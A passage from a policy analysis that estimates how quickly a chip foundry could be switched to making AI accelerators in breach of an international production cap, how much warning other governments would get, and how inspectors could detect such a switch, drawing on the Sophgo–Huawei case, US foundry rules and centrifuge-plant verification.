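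TSMC's figures for microcontrollers, the small processors that run a car's brakes, windows and engine, show the same gradual rise. In July 2021 its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that output in the first half of the year had been about 30% higher than a year earlier, and that he expected an increase of close to 60% for the full year. If output was similar in both halves of 2020, the second half of 2021 would have to be about 90% higher:

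```
(1.3 + x) / 2 = 1.6   ->   x = 1.9
```

The step-by-step method predicts two to four months for the first car chips. Most microcontrollers use older processes with fewer masks, so assuming 35 to 45 masks and 1 to 1.5 days per layer, the wafers take five to ten weeks. Packaging and testing take another four to eight weeks. This estimate fits the early rise in output, but it doesn't predict how long TSMC needed to satisfy its car-chip customers, which depended on how many wafers it could divert from other customers.

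This case is weak evidence about how quickly a fab could switch to accelerators. The chips were simple, needed no HBM or CoWoS, and were mostly designs that TSMC already made. Governments asked for help but didn't take over the fabs, and TSMC still had contracts with its other customers.

### Observed and predicted times

| Case | What the company had at the start | Observed or reported | Predicted |
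|---|---|---|---|
| H20 restart, 2025 | Masks, but no booked lines for this chip | 9 months (Huang's estimate, never tested) | 4–8 months, plus the wait for a line |
| H200 restart, 2025–26 | Masks, booked capacity and unknown stocks of parts | About 250,000 in roughly 3 months or less | 1–2 months from stored parts, or 4–8 months from new wafers |
| Ascends at SMIC | Experience with Kirins on the same process | About 8 months (JP Morgan's estimate) | 4–6 months at TSMC's pace with stored HBM |
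| Car chips, 2021 | Masks and established processes | First rise within 3 months, minimum needs after 5–6 | 2–4 months for the first chips |

The predictions are reasonably accurate for a restart at a normal pace in an experienced fab, but too short for SMIC. They are also of little use for assessing a company whose stocks are unknown, because the H200's starting point could change the estimate from eight months to one.

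None of the four cases tests the fastest estimate, in which the first wafers leave the fab after about seven weeks, because in each case the foundry kept serving its other customers. That estimate still depends on Rapidus's figure for hot lots in its competitors' fabs.

### Would a government be faster or slower?

A determined government could probably beat most of these commercial times. TSMC had to fit the H20 and the car chips around orders from customers it wanted to keep. A government could cancel those orders, which would have saved between 5 and 22 weeks in the H20's case. Huang also said he would restart the H20 only if he received enough orders, and Nvidia stopped making the H200 when import approvals were slow. A government that wanted accelerators for itself wouldn't need to wait for buyers or licences, and it could accept a yield low enough to ruin a company.

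But Nvidia and TSMC also had help that a government breaking an agreement might lose. Throughout the restarts, memory makers delivered stacks, toolmakers serviced their machines, and chemical companies filled orders. If other governments ordered these suppliers to withdraw, the fab would have to rely on its own engineers and the spare parts it had in stock.

SMIC gives some idea of how a fab copes with export controls. Since October 2022, US rules have restricted its access to advanced equipment, parts, software updates, maintenance and technical advice. Industry experts told CSIS in 2023 that China's toolmakers together could supply less than 10% of the types of advanced equipment that a 7-nanometre fab needs. SMIC still kept its lines running and improved its process. Its wafers take about twice as long to make as TSMC's, but the controls may explain only part of that, because SMIC also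 had less experience with the process.

SMIC had time to prepare, too. According to Patel and colleagues, the United States announces controls on a predictable schedule, while Japan and the Netherlands often follow six months later or not at all. Chinese companies use the gap to order years' worth of equipment. YMTC, a Chinese memory maker, also had more than 800 people working full-time for two years to replace its American suppliers, according to CSIS. Even so, the controls forced it to drop its plans for a more advanced product, at least temporarily.

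A fab that lost its suppliers without warning would be worse off than SMIC, especially if it used EUV scanners. SMIC has none, so we can't tell from its record how long they would keep working without ASML's engineers. For an open breakout lasting a few months, the stock of spare parts could matter more than the fab's normal cycle time.

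## Adding up the time and the warning in an open breakout

A party that breaks the cap openly, with masks and memory already in storage, could have its first accelerators after about 11 weeks. With a finished design but no masks or memory, it would need at least 15 weeks. Without a design, it would need anywhere from half a year to two and a half years. These totals come from putting the earlier estimates into one formula:

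```
breakout time =  the longer of (design + masks + logic wafers) and (memory)
               + packaging and test
               + N / r
```

As before, N is the number of accelerators wanted and r is the monthly output. Mask preparation adds time only to the logic line, because a memory maker can start its DRAM wafers on the first day without waiting for the masks.

| Weeks | Everything prepared | Design only | No design |
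|---|---|---|---|
| Design and masks | 0 | 1–6 | 13–104 |
| Logic wafers | 7–17 | 7–17 | 7–17 |
| Memory, made at the same time | 0 (in storage) | 11–26 | 11–26 |
| Longer of the two lines | 7–17 | 11–26 | 20–121 |
| Packaging and test | 4–8 | 4–8 | 4–8 |
| **First accelerators** | **11–25** | **15–34** | **24–129** |

The low values apply if every plant puts the accelerators ahead of all other work, and the high values apply at a normal commercial pace. "Everything prepared" means having a mask set, a stock of HBM, and packaging parts, but no finished dies, which is roughly what a fab with a legal quota might have.

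The least certain number is the 11 weeks for rushed memory production, which assumes that priority speeds up a memory plant as much as a logic fab. If priority saved no time at the memory plant, a party with only a design would wait at least 30 weeks. Nvidia's estimate of nine months to restart H20 production is longer than any time in the first two columns, but it included waiting for a place in a busy fab.

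In the last column, 13 weeks is the time to adapt a design from a closely related node, and 104 weeks is the time to design an accelerator from scratch. A new design might also need a respin, which would add three months or more.

### How many accelerators would be enough?

The quantity N depends on the model the party wants to train. Developers measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, so:

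```
chips = operations in the run / (speed of one chip x share in use x seconds)

one chip, 90 days:  10^15 x 0.4 x 7.8 million  =  about 3.1 x 10^21 operations
```

The speed of 10^15 operations a second is close to that of Nvidia's H100. The share in use is below 100% because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another.

| Training run | Chips | Wafers at 45 good dies each | Wafers at 32 good dies each |
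|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | about 320 | about 7 | about 10 |
| 5 × 10^26 operations | about 160,000 | about 3,600 | about 5,000 |

A wafer has room for about 65 dies of this size. The earlier calculations are based on half of them working. Getting 45 working dies would require a mature process, or a design that tolerates many faulty cores.

The smaller run matches the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which bans any training run above 10^24 operations. A fab could make enough chips for that run from less than half of one 25-wafer lot. The draft counts 8-bit operations in full, and an H100 performs them twice as fast as 16-bit ones. With 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization, about 130 chips could reach the limit in 90 days. For this limit, N/r is therefore almost zero, and the breakout time is the wait for the first lot.

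Crossing the threshold wouldn't gain a party much. Scher and colleagues set it slightly below the 3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous. A government willing to break an international agreement would presumably want a better model than DeepSeek-V3.

The larger run is a more realistic goal. It is about the size of the largest runs outsiders had estimated by 2025, and the leading developers have probably gone beyond it since. A run ten times that size would need 1.6 million chips, or about 50,000 wafers at the lower yield. A fab that starts 40,000 wafers a month would need a little over five weeks to start that many.

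N could also shrink. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms and data have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the run that takes 160,000 chips today would take about 53,000 after a year and 18,000 after two. Their draft restricts research on AI algorithms partly for this reason.

### Why a wafer gives so few Rubins

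Chiam and colleagues estimated how many accelerators TSMC could make with wafers intended for phones, and their figures look much lower. They expected phone chips to use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. A quarter of those, about 109,000, would yield roughly 0.7 million Rubin accelerators or 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7. That is about 6 Rubins or 14 TPUs per wafer.

Most of the gap comes from the size of a Rubin accelerator. Each one contains two logic dies, both about as large as a lithography machine can print, and smaller chiplets for communication (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026, *Vera Rubin*). Nvidia's main Rubin system is a rack of 72 accelerators, 36 Vera processors and 36 switch chips. Vera's main die is also about as large as a machine can print, and Rubin and Vera both use N3 wafers.

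If the switch chip is as large as the others, each Rubin in a rack needs the equivalent of three full-size dies:

```
2 Rubin dies + half a Vera + half a switch chip  =  3 full-size dies
65 / 3  =  about 22 sets per wafer before any defects
```

Defects would have to ruin about 70% of these sets to leave only 6 Rubins per wafer, unless the estimate includes silicon that this calculation leaves out. SemiAnalysis hasn't published the yield it assumed or said whether it counted the rack's other chips.

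The gap matters less when we compare computing power. Chu and colleagues put Rubin's 16-bit speed at about 1.6 times Blackwell's, which makes one Rubin worth about four H100s. Six Rubins match roughly 26 H100s, not far below the 32 assumed above. The larger training run would need about 40,000 Rubins, or about 6,300 wafers.

The three estimates run from 3,600 to 6,300 wafers. The example fab, which starts 40,000 wafers a month, would start that many in three to five days. It is a big fab, starting slightly more wafers than Chiam and colleagues estimate for the whole N3 phone business (about 36,000 a month). But a fab a quarter of its size would still need less than three weeks.

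### Latency in a fab, throughput in a centrifuge plant

Nearly all of a fab's breakout time passes before it finishes its first chips, whereas a centrifuge plant spends nearly all of its time accumulating material. The table compares the fastest fab case, with everything prepared and 32 good dies per wafer, with Glaser's plant of 2,000 centrifuges starting from 3.5% uranium.

| | Wait for the first output | Making the full quantity | Total | Total at half capacity |
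|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fab, 160,000 accelerators | 77 days | 4 days | 81 days | 85 days |
| Centrifuge plant, 28 kg at 90% | 5 days | 93 days | 98 days | 191 days |

The fab and the centrifuge plant have similar total breakout times, but halving capacity adds four days for the fab and about three months for the centrifuge plant. If production accounts for a share s of the breakout time, halving capacity multiplies the total by 1 + s. Here s is about 5% for the fab and 95% for the centrifuge plant.

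An enrichment agreement can therefore make a breakout slower by limiting the number of centrifuges, but closing half of a fab would add almost no delay under a chip agreement. To add a longer delay, the agreement would have to remove the masks, the stocks of HBM or the EUV scanners, and the scanners would take longest to replace.

This contrast depends on the number of chips. Production takes as long as the initial wait when N equals L × r, which is about 3.2 million H100-class chips for the example fab. For larger quantities, capacity matters more than latency. Matching all the accelerators in the world, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, would take the fab about a year of production.

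A limited memory supply could make production capacity matter at a smaller number of chips. A tenth of the world's HBM could equip 125,000 Rubins a month, equal to about 500,000 H100s. At that rate, producing about 1.3 million H100-equivalents would take as long as the initial wait. In about ten days, the same memory supply would equip enough chips for the run of 5 × 10^26 operations.

The contrast is weaker when an enrichment plant starts with 60% uranium. The plant then needs only about eight days of production after a few days of settling, so halving its centrifuges would lengthen the breakout by about two-thirds.

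Stored dies make a chip breakout more like enrichment, because once the first accelerators come out, after four to eight weeks, output depends on the packaging plant's capacity. If the plant could finish 20,000 a month, 160,000 would take eight months, and at half that capacity they would take sixteen. A stock of dies can also be large compared with what a fab produces. US government sources put Huawei's capacity to make Ascends in 2025 at 200,000, but according to Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, others projected 700,000 or more once they counted dies from TSMC. An assessor who finds stored dies should therefore count packaging machines, much as nuclear inspectors count centrifuges.

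### From finished chips to a trained model

The accelerators still have to be installed in a data centre and complete a training run. Assembling the servers should be quick. According to Chu and colleagues, Nvidia's chief executive said that one Rubin tray, which holds four accelerators, takes five minutes to assemble, compared with two hours for the previous generation. Even at two hours each, 250 people could assemble the 10,000 trays for 40,000 Rubins in ten working days. A party that copied the whole rack would also need 20,000 Vera processors and 20,000 switch chips, and each of these two designs needs its own set of masks. Using older servers with eight accelerators would avoid some of this work.

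Building the data centre could take longer than building the servers. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100s with about 10 megawatts of power, so 160,000 would need about 160 megawatts. The AI company xAI says it built its Colossus data centre in Tennessee in 122 days, then took another 92 days to double it from 100,000 chips to 200,000. These are the company's own figures for an unusually fast project. A party could build the site while the wafers were in the fab, or beforehand if the agreement allowed empty data centres. If the building and power were ready, installation might add two to four weeks after the last delivery.

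| Weeks | Everything prepared | Design only | No design |
|---|---|---|---|
| First accelerators | 11–25 | 15–34 | 24–129 |
| The rest of the 160,000 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Installation | 2–4 | 2–4 | 2–4 |
| Training | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| **Trained model** | **27–44** | **31–53** | **40–148** |

The second row assumes that packaging keeps up. About 16 Rubin-sized units fit on an interposer wafer, so 40,000 Rubins need about 2,500 wafers. A plant would need a capacity of roughly 10,000 wafers a month to process them in a week, and a smaller plant would add weeks or months to the time in this row.

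The 13 weeks of training are a choice. A party could make more chips and finish the run sooner. If training time fell in exact proportion to the number of chips, the best number would be the one for which production and training took equally long:

```
days = N/r + W/N            W = 160,000 chips x 90 days = 14.4 million chip-days
best N = sqrt(W x r)        r = about 43,000 chips a day

N = 160,000:    4 + 90  =  94 days
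N = 780,000:   18 + 18  =  about 37 days
```

With nearly five times as many chips, the party would save about eight weeks. It would also need nearly five times as much memory, packaging and electricity, and real training runs lose some efficiency when developers spread them over more chips. Fab capacity matters a little more on this plan, since halving it would lengthen the 37 days to about 52. But electricity might become the main limit, because 780,000 H100-class chips need almost 800 megawatts.

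### When others would know

In an open breakout, other governments would hear within a day or so from inspectors, phone makers or equipment suppliers, which leaves nearly the whole breakout time as warning. In the fastest case, the events might run like this:

| Time since the breach | What the party is doing | What others could still disrupt |
|---|---|---|
| First week | Turns inspectors away, sets phone wafers aside, starts all 5,000 accelerator wafers | Every later step |
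| Week 7 | Takes the first finished wafers out of the fab | Packaging, installation, training |
| Week 12 | Finishes the last of the 160,000 accelerators | Installation and training |
| Week 14 | Starts training | Training |
| Week 27 | Has a trained model | Only the use of the model |

The draft by Scher and colleagues gives a party suspected of a violation 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. That is fast for arms control, since the Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to ten days. But the example fab would have started all the wafers it needed by the time the explanation was due.

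A formal ruling could take much longer, or never come. The draft's Executive Council decides by consensus, and the voting rules don't exclude an accused member, so the United States or China could block a ruling against itself. But any party may act alone if it has credible evidence that another is working towards superintelligence in violation of the agreement. It should normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. The draft then permits cyber operations, chip seizures, and military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort, and the Council reviews these afterwards.

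A party could also leave the agreement lawfully. The draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the party must give up its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, or disable them permanently. Twelve months is longer than the 11 to 34 weeks a party with a finished design would need to produce its first accelerators. A 90-day notice period, like that of the Chemical Weapons Convention, would barely cover the fastest case. But a government that intends to break out has little reason to wait out the notice period, and North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a discouraging precedent.

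There is also an argument for a shorter notice period. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a country outside the agreement that was far behind until it obtained enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit. The signatories would need time to stay ahead of it, and a long notice period could hold them back. The paper also warns that developers could use the last months of an agreement with a fixed end date to prepare. A chip company could likewise spend a year's notice finishing a design and ordering masks, so surrendering equipment during the notice period matters at least as much as the period's length.

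### What they could do in the time left

Cutting off the fab's spare parts, materials and service engineers is the most obvious peaceful response, but it would probably do little against a breakout of this size, because the party needs only a small fraction of the fab's capacity. Stocks that would normally last a month are enough for 40,000 wafers, eight times as many as the party has to process.

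Four of the fab's roughly 27 EUV scanners could expose 5,000 wafers in a month, so the fab could lose most of its scanners, use them for spare parts, and still finish the job, though probably not in seven weeks. A shortage of one rare part or a perishable chemical could still stop production. There are no public figures for how long an advanced fab can run without its suppliers. SMIC's experience doesn't settle the question because, according to Rhodium Group, ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron could still service its machines.

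An embargo mainly lowers throughput, so it would do more to stop a party that wanted millions of chips. Against a smaller breakout, governments would do better to withhold high-bandwidth memory (HBM), provided the memory makers' governments agree and the party has no HBM plants or stock of its own.

Sabotage would affect a fab differently than an enrichment plant. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used to destroy many of Iran's centrifuges around 2010. An enrichment plant that loses some of its centrifuges keeps working at a lower rate, and the operator keeps the uranium it has already enriched. If sabotage ruins a fab's unfinished wafers, the party has to start again from blank ones. Losing them in the sixth week would therefore set the party back about six weeks, however large the fab was.

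Few governments would want to destroy the fab, since they may depend on it for their own phones and computers. The data centre is a more likely target. Scher and colleagues think governments could probably shut one down without much collateral damage. A site with 160,000 accelerators would also be hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, and this one would be 16 times as large. In the fastest case, other governments would have about 15 weeks to act between the last accelerator and the end of training. But waiting until then would give up the chance to stop the breakout earlier, and the party could spread its chips over several sites.

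### The accelerators already in use

A party that already owns enough accelerators doesn't need a fab to break out. In 2025, Just Security described Colossus as the world's largest AI cluster, with 200,000 high-end chips. That is more than the 160,000 needed for a run of 5 × 10^26 operations. With the chips already installed, the party would need only the 13 weeks of training, compared with at least 27 weeks if it had to make the chips first.

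Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China without linking them to a company. The other 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. The untraced chips alone could supply the example run many times over, if someone could gather enough of them in one place.

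For the United States or China, existing chips are almost certainly the quicker route, and a cap on production can't close it. An agreement gives only as much warning as the fastest route it leaves open, so limiting new chips adds no warning time until governments have some control over existing ones.

The Scher draft tries to establish that control by requiring countries to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared data centres, open to inspectors, within 120 days. Scher and colleagues also suggest that the United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters. If these measures worked, a party that started an illegal training run might lose its chips within days. How soon it could try again would then depend on how quickly the fab could make new ones.

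*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses sensors that could reveal what chips are doing from their power use and network traffic. It estimates that producing enough of them could take from many months to a couple of years, for a world stock that it put in the low millions of chips. Covering 20.2 million chips would probably take longer, so existing chips would be the weaker point in the first years of an agreement.

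New production matters more to countries that own few accelerators. Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Most other governments couldn't commandeer a data centre as large as Colossus. A government with a leading fab on its territory but few large data centres would have a better chance of getting accelerators by switching the fab's production.

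A cap also stops the existing stock from growing, which may be the best argument for having one. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how such growth affects an agreement between two rival countries to pause AI development. In its example, the follower starts six months behind, and computing power doubles every six months while both sides keep to the pause. The follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position if it cheated at the start, but only 5.74 months if it cheated after two years, because it would have far more chips by then.

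Gan subtracts the time a government needs to respond from this catch-up time to get the difference, which he calls the response window. As the window shrinks, each side has to spend more on monitoring to deter the other. In his example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, when the window falls below 6.89 months. He stresses that the inputs are illustrative, and his result depends on assumptions about what each country gains from cooperating. The window shrinks because the number of chips keeps growing, so in this model a cap that allowed only the replacement of old chips would keep it from shrinking, even if nobody ever tried to break out by switching a fab.

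Governments could go further and remove the existing chips too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the supply chain that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild enough for a breakout. They decided against proposing this because they think governments can track the chips, and because people would lose the use of today's AI systems.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also lists dismantling data centres, chips or chip production among the ways to lengthen breakout times. But it warns that once AI systems can automate AI research, a breakout might be very short even with limited computing power. Governments might then have to delete those systems and go back to weaker ones, and other countries would find it hard to verify that they had.

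## Estimating the warning in a covert switch

When a party switches a fab covertly, other governments have to detect the switch themselves. Their warning time is still breakout time minus detection delay, but the detection delay is now the harder of the two to estimate. The months a wafer spends in the fab help them detect the switch only if someone inspects it there. Suppose a fab runs a single batch of accelerators that takes four months. Inspectors who come on one random day a year have a one-in-three chance of visiting while the batch is in the line. If they came every month, they would have about four chances to find it.

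### What each stage shows an inspector

The table lists what inspectors could see and how long they would then have before the first accelerators are ready, based on the stage times estimated earlier. The low figures are for a party that rushes every step, and the high figures are for one that works at an ordinary pace.

| What inspectors see | Weeks until the first accelerators |
|---|---|
| Extra DRAM wafers for HBM entering a memory plant | 15–34 |
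| A mask shop starting a new accelerator mask set | 12–31 |
| A lot entering the fab as a new product | 11–25 |
| A half-finished accelerator wafer | 8–17 |
| Accelerator dies at wafer test | 4–8 |
| HBM and interposers arriving at a packaging plant | 4–8 |
| Finished accelerators leaving the packaging plant | 0 |

Every row except the first assumes that the party already has its HBM. If the party had enough HBM in storage, inspectors would never see the sign in the first row.

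Masks are worth checking because a party needs a full set whether it wants 300 chips or a million. A mask register would record the set, but not how many wafers the fab later printed with it.

A fab's software keeps a record of every lot, including its product code, the steps it has been through and the machine it goes to next. Inspectors could compare the number of lots under each code with what the fab has declared. But the foundry writes these records itself, so inspectors would also need to look at some wafers.

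An inspector can tell some chips apart fairly early in production. After the first few layers, the dies form a visible grid, and the inspector can measure a die without seeing the circuit in detail. Die size is enough to distinguish the largest accelerator dies from phone processors, but not to identify an accelerator built from several small dies.

During wafer testing, a machine presses a card of fine needles onto each die. Each card fits only one arrangement of contacts, so a new card means a new product.

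Inspectors also have to decide where a fab ends. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes two SMIC fabs joined by a bridge, along which an automated track can carry wafers between them. They can operate almost as one fab, but US export rules treated them separately. One was on a US blacklist for its advanced chips, while the other could import many advanced tools because it declared that it ran only older processes. An agreement should therefore count buildings as one site if wafers can travel between them, even if the buildings have different names.

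According to the same article, CXMT's advanced DRAM came under the 2022 US controls, which applied below a certain feature size. In 2023 a new way of calculating that size put the company back outside the controls, although its process hadn't changed. A cap would face the same problem if it defined permitted chips by a number that could shift with a small change in how it is measured.

### Checking lots at random

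A fab that starts 40,000 wafers a month starts 1,600 lots. Suppose inspectors pick 50 lots at random each month and identify the product in each. That is two or three checks per working day, which seems manageable.

Suppose also that the party wants the 160,000 chips needed for the larger training run. At 45 good dies per wafer, it needs about 3,600 wafers, or 144 lots. Spread evenly over a year, that is 12 lots a month.

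```
chance of finding at least one  =  1 - (1 - switched lots / all lots)^checks

12 lots in one month:    1 - (1 - 12/1600)^50    =  31%
12 lots every month:     1 - 0.686^12            =  99% over the year
1 lot, once:             50/1600                 =  3%
```

Running the lots slowly barely changes the party's chance of being caught. If the party ran all 144 lots in one month, the same 50 checks would again have a 99% chance of finding one. That chance depends on how many lots the party needs in total and what share of all lots the inspectors check.

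Making 160,000 chips this way would take about 17 months: a year to start all the lots, four months for the last lot to get through the fab, and a month or more for packaging and testing. Inspectors would have an even chance of finding a switched lot within two months and a 90% chance within about six. The typical warning before the party had all its chips would therefore be around 15 months, with a 90% chance of at least 11. After two months, none of the switched wafers would have left the fab. After six, the party might have about 27,000 good dies and few finished accelerators, if any. If someone is checking, breaking the cap slowly therefore gives much more warning than an open breakout.

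The roughly 320 chips needed for a run of 10^24 operations would take only seven wafers, which fit in a single lot, and the inspectors would miss that lot 97% of the time. To have a 90% chance of finding it, they would need to check 1,440 of the 1,600 lots. A party that wants only 320 chips could more easily take them from the millions already in use, so this gap is less serious than it looks. To close the gap, inspectors would do better to check masks than wafers. If they could read the identity of the mask each time a scanner loaded one, they would cover every lot.

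One assumption behind these estimates is that inspectors recognise an accelerator whenever they check one. If they recognised only half, the chance of detection would fall to about 17% a month and 90% over the year, which is still useful.

The other assumption, that the random draw includes every lot in the fab, is more fragile because inspectors can't draw a lot that isn't on the list. They would need independent evidence of the total, such as deliveries of blank wafers, the number of exposures each scanner has made, and a count of the carriers in the building. Without this evidence, the 99% figure applies only if the list is complete.

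If a fab may legally make some accelerators, inspectors can't establish a violation just by recognising one. Suppose its quota is 200 accelerator lots a month and it starts 212. In a year of sampling, inspectors would expect to find about 80 accelerator lots, compared with about 75 if the fab was complying. Chance alone would often produce a difference that small. The fab would therefore have to declare each accelerator lot by its number before starting it. Inspectors could then treat any undeclared accelerator lot as a violation, and the odds of detection would be the same as at a fab that isn't allowed to make accelerators.

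### Huawei's dies at TSMC

Huawei's use of Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company, is the best-documented case of a foundry making accelerators for a barred buyer. US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. According to a letter from the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), Sophgo ordered about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC as if the chips were its own, and diverted them to Huawei in 2023 and 2024.

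TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, exposed the scheme in October 2024 when it opened one of Huawei's best accelerators and found a TSMC-made die inside, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024). By the end of that week, Reuters reported that TSMC had suspended shipments to Sophgo (via Republic World's *TSMC suspended shipments to China firm after chip found on Huawei processor*, 2024). Sophgo denied any link with Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* noted that the chip Sophgo had ordered closely resembled the original Ascend 910, which TSMC had made for Huawei.

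Outsiders were slow to realise how big the scheme was. A few days after the teardown became public, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote that Huawei had obtained thousands of wafers through Sophgo and other design companies, which they called a fairly low volume compared with SMIC's production. By April 2025, Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, estimated the total at nearly 3 million chips, according to The Japan Times (2025). SemiAnalysis later reached a similar estimate. At about 41 good dies per wafer, 3 million dies would take about 73,000 wafers, or 2,900 lots, which is 20 times as many lots as in the sampling example.

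The public record doesn't show when in 2023 the production began, so the detection delay was between 10 and 22 months. In the sampling example, a delay of that length would mean anything from seven months of warning to detection five months too late.

The consequences took even longer. The United States blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025, as Verdict reported. TSMC faced a possible penalty of $1 billion or more. The rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, according to BusinessWorld's *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe*, so transactions worth $500 million could bring a $1 billion fine. In August 2026, nearly two years after the teardown, the House Select Committee on China still described the penalty as potential. By then the dies were in Huawei's accelerators or its warehouses.

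Sophgo deceived TSMC about the customer, but it could hardly have hidden the product, because TSMC made the masks, processed the wafers and knew how big the die was. An inspector enforcing a cap would check what the chip was before checking who had bought it, so a front company wouldn't help much in evading the cap. If all 2,900 lots had passed through our example fab over two years, 50 checks a month would have had a 98% chance of finding at least one of them in the first month.

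The case is too reassuring in another way. TSMC stopped deliveries within days of the discovery because it had been misled and had a lot to lose. A state breaking a cap might have the foundry's full cooperation. The foundry's declarations and lot records would then be weak evidence by themselves, and nobody there would stop production when the violation became known.

A teardown would still work in a covert switch because it relies on the chip rather than on paperwork. Specialists can often tell who made a chip from the dimensions of its transistors and wiring. TechInsights could examine an Ascend because Huawei sells them. But if a government kept its accelerators in its own data centres, outsiders would have far fewer chances to get one, and even a successful teardown can happen only after the chip is finished.

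### The US foundry rule

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department responded to the Sophgo case with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. Before that, a foundry could largely rely on what its customer said about a chip. Under the rule, a foundry or packaging company that exports a logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a newer one, must presume the chip is a restricted AI chip unless someone qualified shows otherwise.

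A design company that the US government had approved, or that met the conditions to count as authorised, could overcome the presumption by vouching for its own chip. For other designers, the foundry or an approved packaging company could overcome it by attesting to what the finished chip contained, including its number of transistors and whether it had HBM. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Tom's Hardware) gives the threshold as 30 billion transistors. Foundries also had to file quarterly reports and forms on how they had vetted their customers.

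A transistor count would suit a fab inspector too, because it doesn't require the design file. The inspector could estimate it well enough by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors the node fits into a square millimetre. TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits roughly 90 million, so a die the size of the Ascend 910B's (665 square millimetres) would have about 60 billion, twice the threshold.

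By the manufacturers' counts, Apple's A17 Pro phone processor has 19 billion transistors and Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion. A limit of 30 billion separates these two chips, but it doesn't separate accelerators from the biggest laptop processors, since Apple's M3 Max has 92 billion. Checking for HBM would, but inspectors can do that only at the packaging stage, with 4 to 8 weeks left. The delay matters less for an export control, because customs officers can still stop a finished chip, but a production cap needs evidence from the wafer.

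Quarterly reports are also slow for this purpose. Even if a report covered wafer starts and arrived the day the quarter ended, a wafer started on the first day of the quarter would already be three months into a four-month production process.

For a year and a half it wasn't clear that the rule had any force. It depended on a worldwide licence requirement in a separate regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce that regulation. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that this had accidentally removed the licence requirement and reopened the route Huawei had used. The Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China was also worried, but he called the problem an ambiguity and wrote that, as far as his committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had kept following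 the rule. If he was right, the doubt had little practical effect. Still, a change in one regulation had undermined the monitoring required by another, apparently by accident.

The government fixed this in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. It also gives the foundry controls their own licence requirement, which applies to any destination if the designer of an advanced AI chip is neither approved nor authorised (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The new rule took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

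Under the new version, foundries and packagers lose two of the ways to overcome the presumption if the designer or its ultimate parent is based in China, in other countries on certain US control lists, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. A low transistor count and the absence of HBM are no longer enough for these designers, who generally need to be approved or authorised themselves. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that designers of advanced chips from some friendly countries, such as Israel, can't become authorised either and face immediate disruption unless they already have approval.

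Delays seem to have started within days. According to Tom's Hardware, Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC had put several shipments on hold while it checked them, and a source told the paper that the holds affected phone processors and chips for self-driving cars. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) notes that TSMC hasn't confirmed this. Nobody has published the number of shipments or how long the checks take.

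A cap could adopt the rule's presumption by counting every lot on an advanced node against the quota unless the fab had shown that the lot held permitted chips. Inspectors then wouldn't have to prove that a doubtful wafer held accelerators. The rest of the rule is less useful because it relies on foundries to police their customers, which can work against a company like Sophgo but not against a government that controls the foundry.

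### What enrichment inspectors have that fab inspectors lack

Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016), in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, study a much bigger plant than any of Iran's. Its eight separate units have a total capacity of 4 million SWU a year, enough to fuel about 30 large reactors. If the operator re-piped one unit to make weapons-grade uranium and fed it with 5% material from the other seven, the plant could produce 12 significant quantities a month, or 17 if it also had ten days' output of 5% uranium in storage. The IAEA's formal detection goals are far too slow for a plant like this, so Goldston and colleagues look for instruments that could raise an alarm with no inspector present.

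The main idea is to keep a running account of the uranium. Monitors on the pipes at the edge of each unit detect gamma rays from uranium-235 and measure the pressure and temperature of the gas, which together give the enrichment level. Scales under the cylinders show how much uranium enters and leaves. If the amounts don't match, or the enrichment is too high, inspectors know almost at once that something is wrong.

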